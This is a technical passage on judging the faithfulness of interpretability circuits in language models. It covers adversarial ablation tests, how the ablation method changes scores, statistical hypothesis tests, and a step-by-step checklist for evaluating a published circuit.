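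The problem also occurs in other models and with other units, but nobody knows how common or severe it is. GPT-2 small has attention heads that make the right answer less likely, and some circuits in the MIB benchmark performed the task better than the full model because they left such parts out. Wang and colleagues also found that removing some parts affected their circuit and the full model very differently.

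How much adversarial ablation matters depends on what the researchers claim. These six subcomponents can produce "her" by themselves, and adversarial ablation doesn't undermine a paper that claims only this. But many readers will assume that the other subcomponents have no role in this prediction, which is false.

### How much robustness to require

VPD's full decomposition also fails if the attack is long enough. In this test, the adversary could remove any subcomponents that VPD had marked as unneeded, on ordinary text instead of a single prompt:

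| Adjustment steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the attacked model does much worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

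The researchers would like VPD to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every possible attack, since an adversary can add up the slight interference from inactive circuits. Suppose there are n inactive circuits, and each changes the output by 0.01 in a random direction. Their total effect is typically about 0.01√n, but an adversary that keeps only the circuits pushing one way can raise it to about 0.005n:

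| Inactive circuits | Typical interference | Adversarial interference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 |

The gap grows with the number of circuits, so complete robustness is hardest in the networks with the most superposition. If we required complete robustness, we would have to count thousands of inactive circuits as needed on every input, and no circuit we found would be small.

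Bushnaq and colleagues make the attack less sensitive to such accidents by using the same masks for a whole batch of text. In the test above, the adversary had to use one set of masks for 128 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 65,000 token positions. Interference that helps the adversary at one position will often hurt it at another, so a successful attack should reveal a systematic flaw, and the collapse at 160 steps is harder to dismiss as noise. But the adversary still has nearly 39,000 masks to adjust, so some of the damage could come from fitting those particular passages.

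The attack on the princess circuit only had to work on one prompt, so it may have exploited quirks of that prompt. This could explain some of the six-subcomponent circuit's failure, although the larger circuit held up much better against the same attack.

The researchers suggest that the standard should depend on the intended use. For example, someone might want to delete a model's knowledge of biology, without changing its behaviour on other subjects, by removing subcomponents that matter only for biology. This removal is very unlikely to match the worst-case interference on an unrelated text, so a decomposition could be good enough for this purpose even if it fails under a determined attack. Such a standard is sensible for editing, but it is less reassuring if a circuit is supposed to show that a model has no hidden way of producing some behaviour, because then the rare exceptions may be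 what we care about.

They also propose giving each subcomponent a cut-off, the level of accuracy at which a description has to include it, instead of labelling it as needed or not needed. One decomposition could then provide both a short, rough circuit and a longer, more accurate one. This would be more informative than a single "minimal" circuit, whose size depends on the chosen tolerance.

### Different removals, different scores

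Even without an adversary, a circuit's score depends on how researchers remove everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines this for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification. It varies three choices:

- whether to remove whole units or individual connections
- whether to replace a removed activation with an average or with its value on another input
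- whether to treat a unit at different token positions as one unit or several

Keeping heads only at the positions where they matter, rather than at every position, can make a circuit much smaller. In a 15-token sentence, keeping 26 heads at every position means keeping 390 combinations of head and position. If each head matters at only one position, 26 combinations are enough.

Replacing activations with values from other inputs gave systematically lower faithfulness than replacing them with averages. The difference was statistically significant for removing whole units (p = 0.00001) but not for removing connections. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average.

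A small example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 1. A removed unit has the value r, and a neuron that is still running lowers the lead by ReLU(r). On half of the replacement inputs r is 2, and on the other half it is −2. The true average is 0, which leaves the lead at 1. A value from a single input gives a lead of either −1 or 1, for an average of 0. If we instead average r over several randomly chosen inputs, the result falls in between:

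| Inputs in the average | Average lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

The circuit is the same in every row. Its faithfulness ranges from 0% to 92% because positive values of r lower the lead but negative values don't raise it.

Some settings gave Wang and colleagues' circuit a faithfulness above 100% or below 0%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that if Wang and colleagues had seen scores like these, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have included different connections. It concludes that the choice of ablation helps determine what the circuit has to compute. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we know what replaced the ablated parts.

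### Statistical tests

Researchers usually report an average score, which doesn't show whether the result could be due to chance. Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if some assumption were true, so the choice of assumption is important.

One option is to assume that the circuit and the model are equally likely to score higher on any prompt. If the circuit scores higher on all of 20 prompts, we can reject this assumption, because a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about twice in a million trials. But with five prompts, even a higher score on all five would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because the chance of a result that one-sided is 6.25%. A bad circuit can therefore pass because the researchers used too few prompts. It can also pass if its errors on different prompts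 cancel out.

A better test assumes that the circuit is not close enough to the model, and passes the circuit only if the data rule this out. Suppose we allow the circuit's average logit difference to be up to 0.3 away from the model's, and we measure a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.43, which extends past 0.3, so we can't yet conclude that the circuit is within the limit. With four times as many prompts and the same average gap, the interval would shrink to between −0.06 and 0.26, and the circuit would pass. With this test, more data makes a good circuit more likely to pass and a bad one less likely. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel when averaged, so we can apply the same test to the average absolute gap per prompt.

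Another test compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size. If none of 1,000 random circuits does as well, the result is unlikely to be luck. This test is easy to pass because most small random circuits hardly work at all. To test whether the circuit is minimal, we can add random units to it and measure how much the output changes when we remove them. Removing a unit that belongs in the circuit should change the output more than removing a random one.

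A statistical test can't correct for a poor choice of ablation. The contributions of the two units, +3 and −3, cancel out, so if we always removed the units together, they would pass as unneeded at any significance level, given enough prompts.

### Checking a claimed circuit

Someone judging a published circuit can start with the cheapest checks and stop when the claim fails:

1. **Find out what the researchers claim.** They may claim that the circuit can produce the output, that the model needs it, or that nothing else matters. Note the prompts, the output measure, the tolerance and the replacement values.
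2. **Compare individual outputs on new prompts.** Use enough prompts to show that the differences are within the tolerance. A circuit that performs the task better than the model has probably left out something that works against the answer.
3. **Change the ablation.** Try averages and values from other inputs, and remove connections as well as whole units. If the score changes a lot, the claim holds only for the original settings.
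4. **Make the same removals in the circuit and the full model.** If removing a unit ruins the model's answer but not the circuit's, as in the bracket example, the circuit is incomplete.
5. **Attack the parts outside the circuit.** Use the same masks on many prompts, and report the damage after several different numbers of steps. Attack random circuits of the same size for comparison. This check matters most if the researchers claim that the other parts are unneeded.
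6. **Predict something new about the full model.** Choose an input or an edit that played no part in the search, and write down the expected result first. A list of units and the strengths of their connections may not be enough for this. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the model's answer from their own graphs alone.
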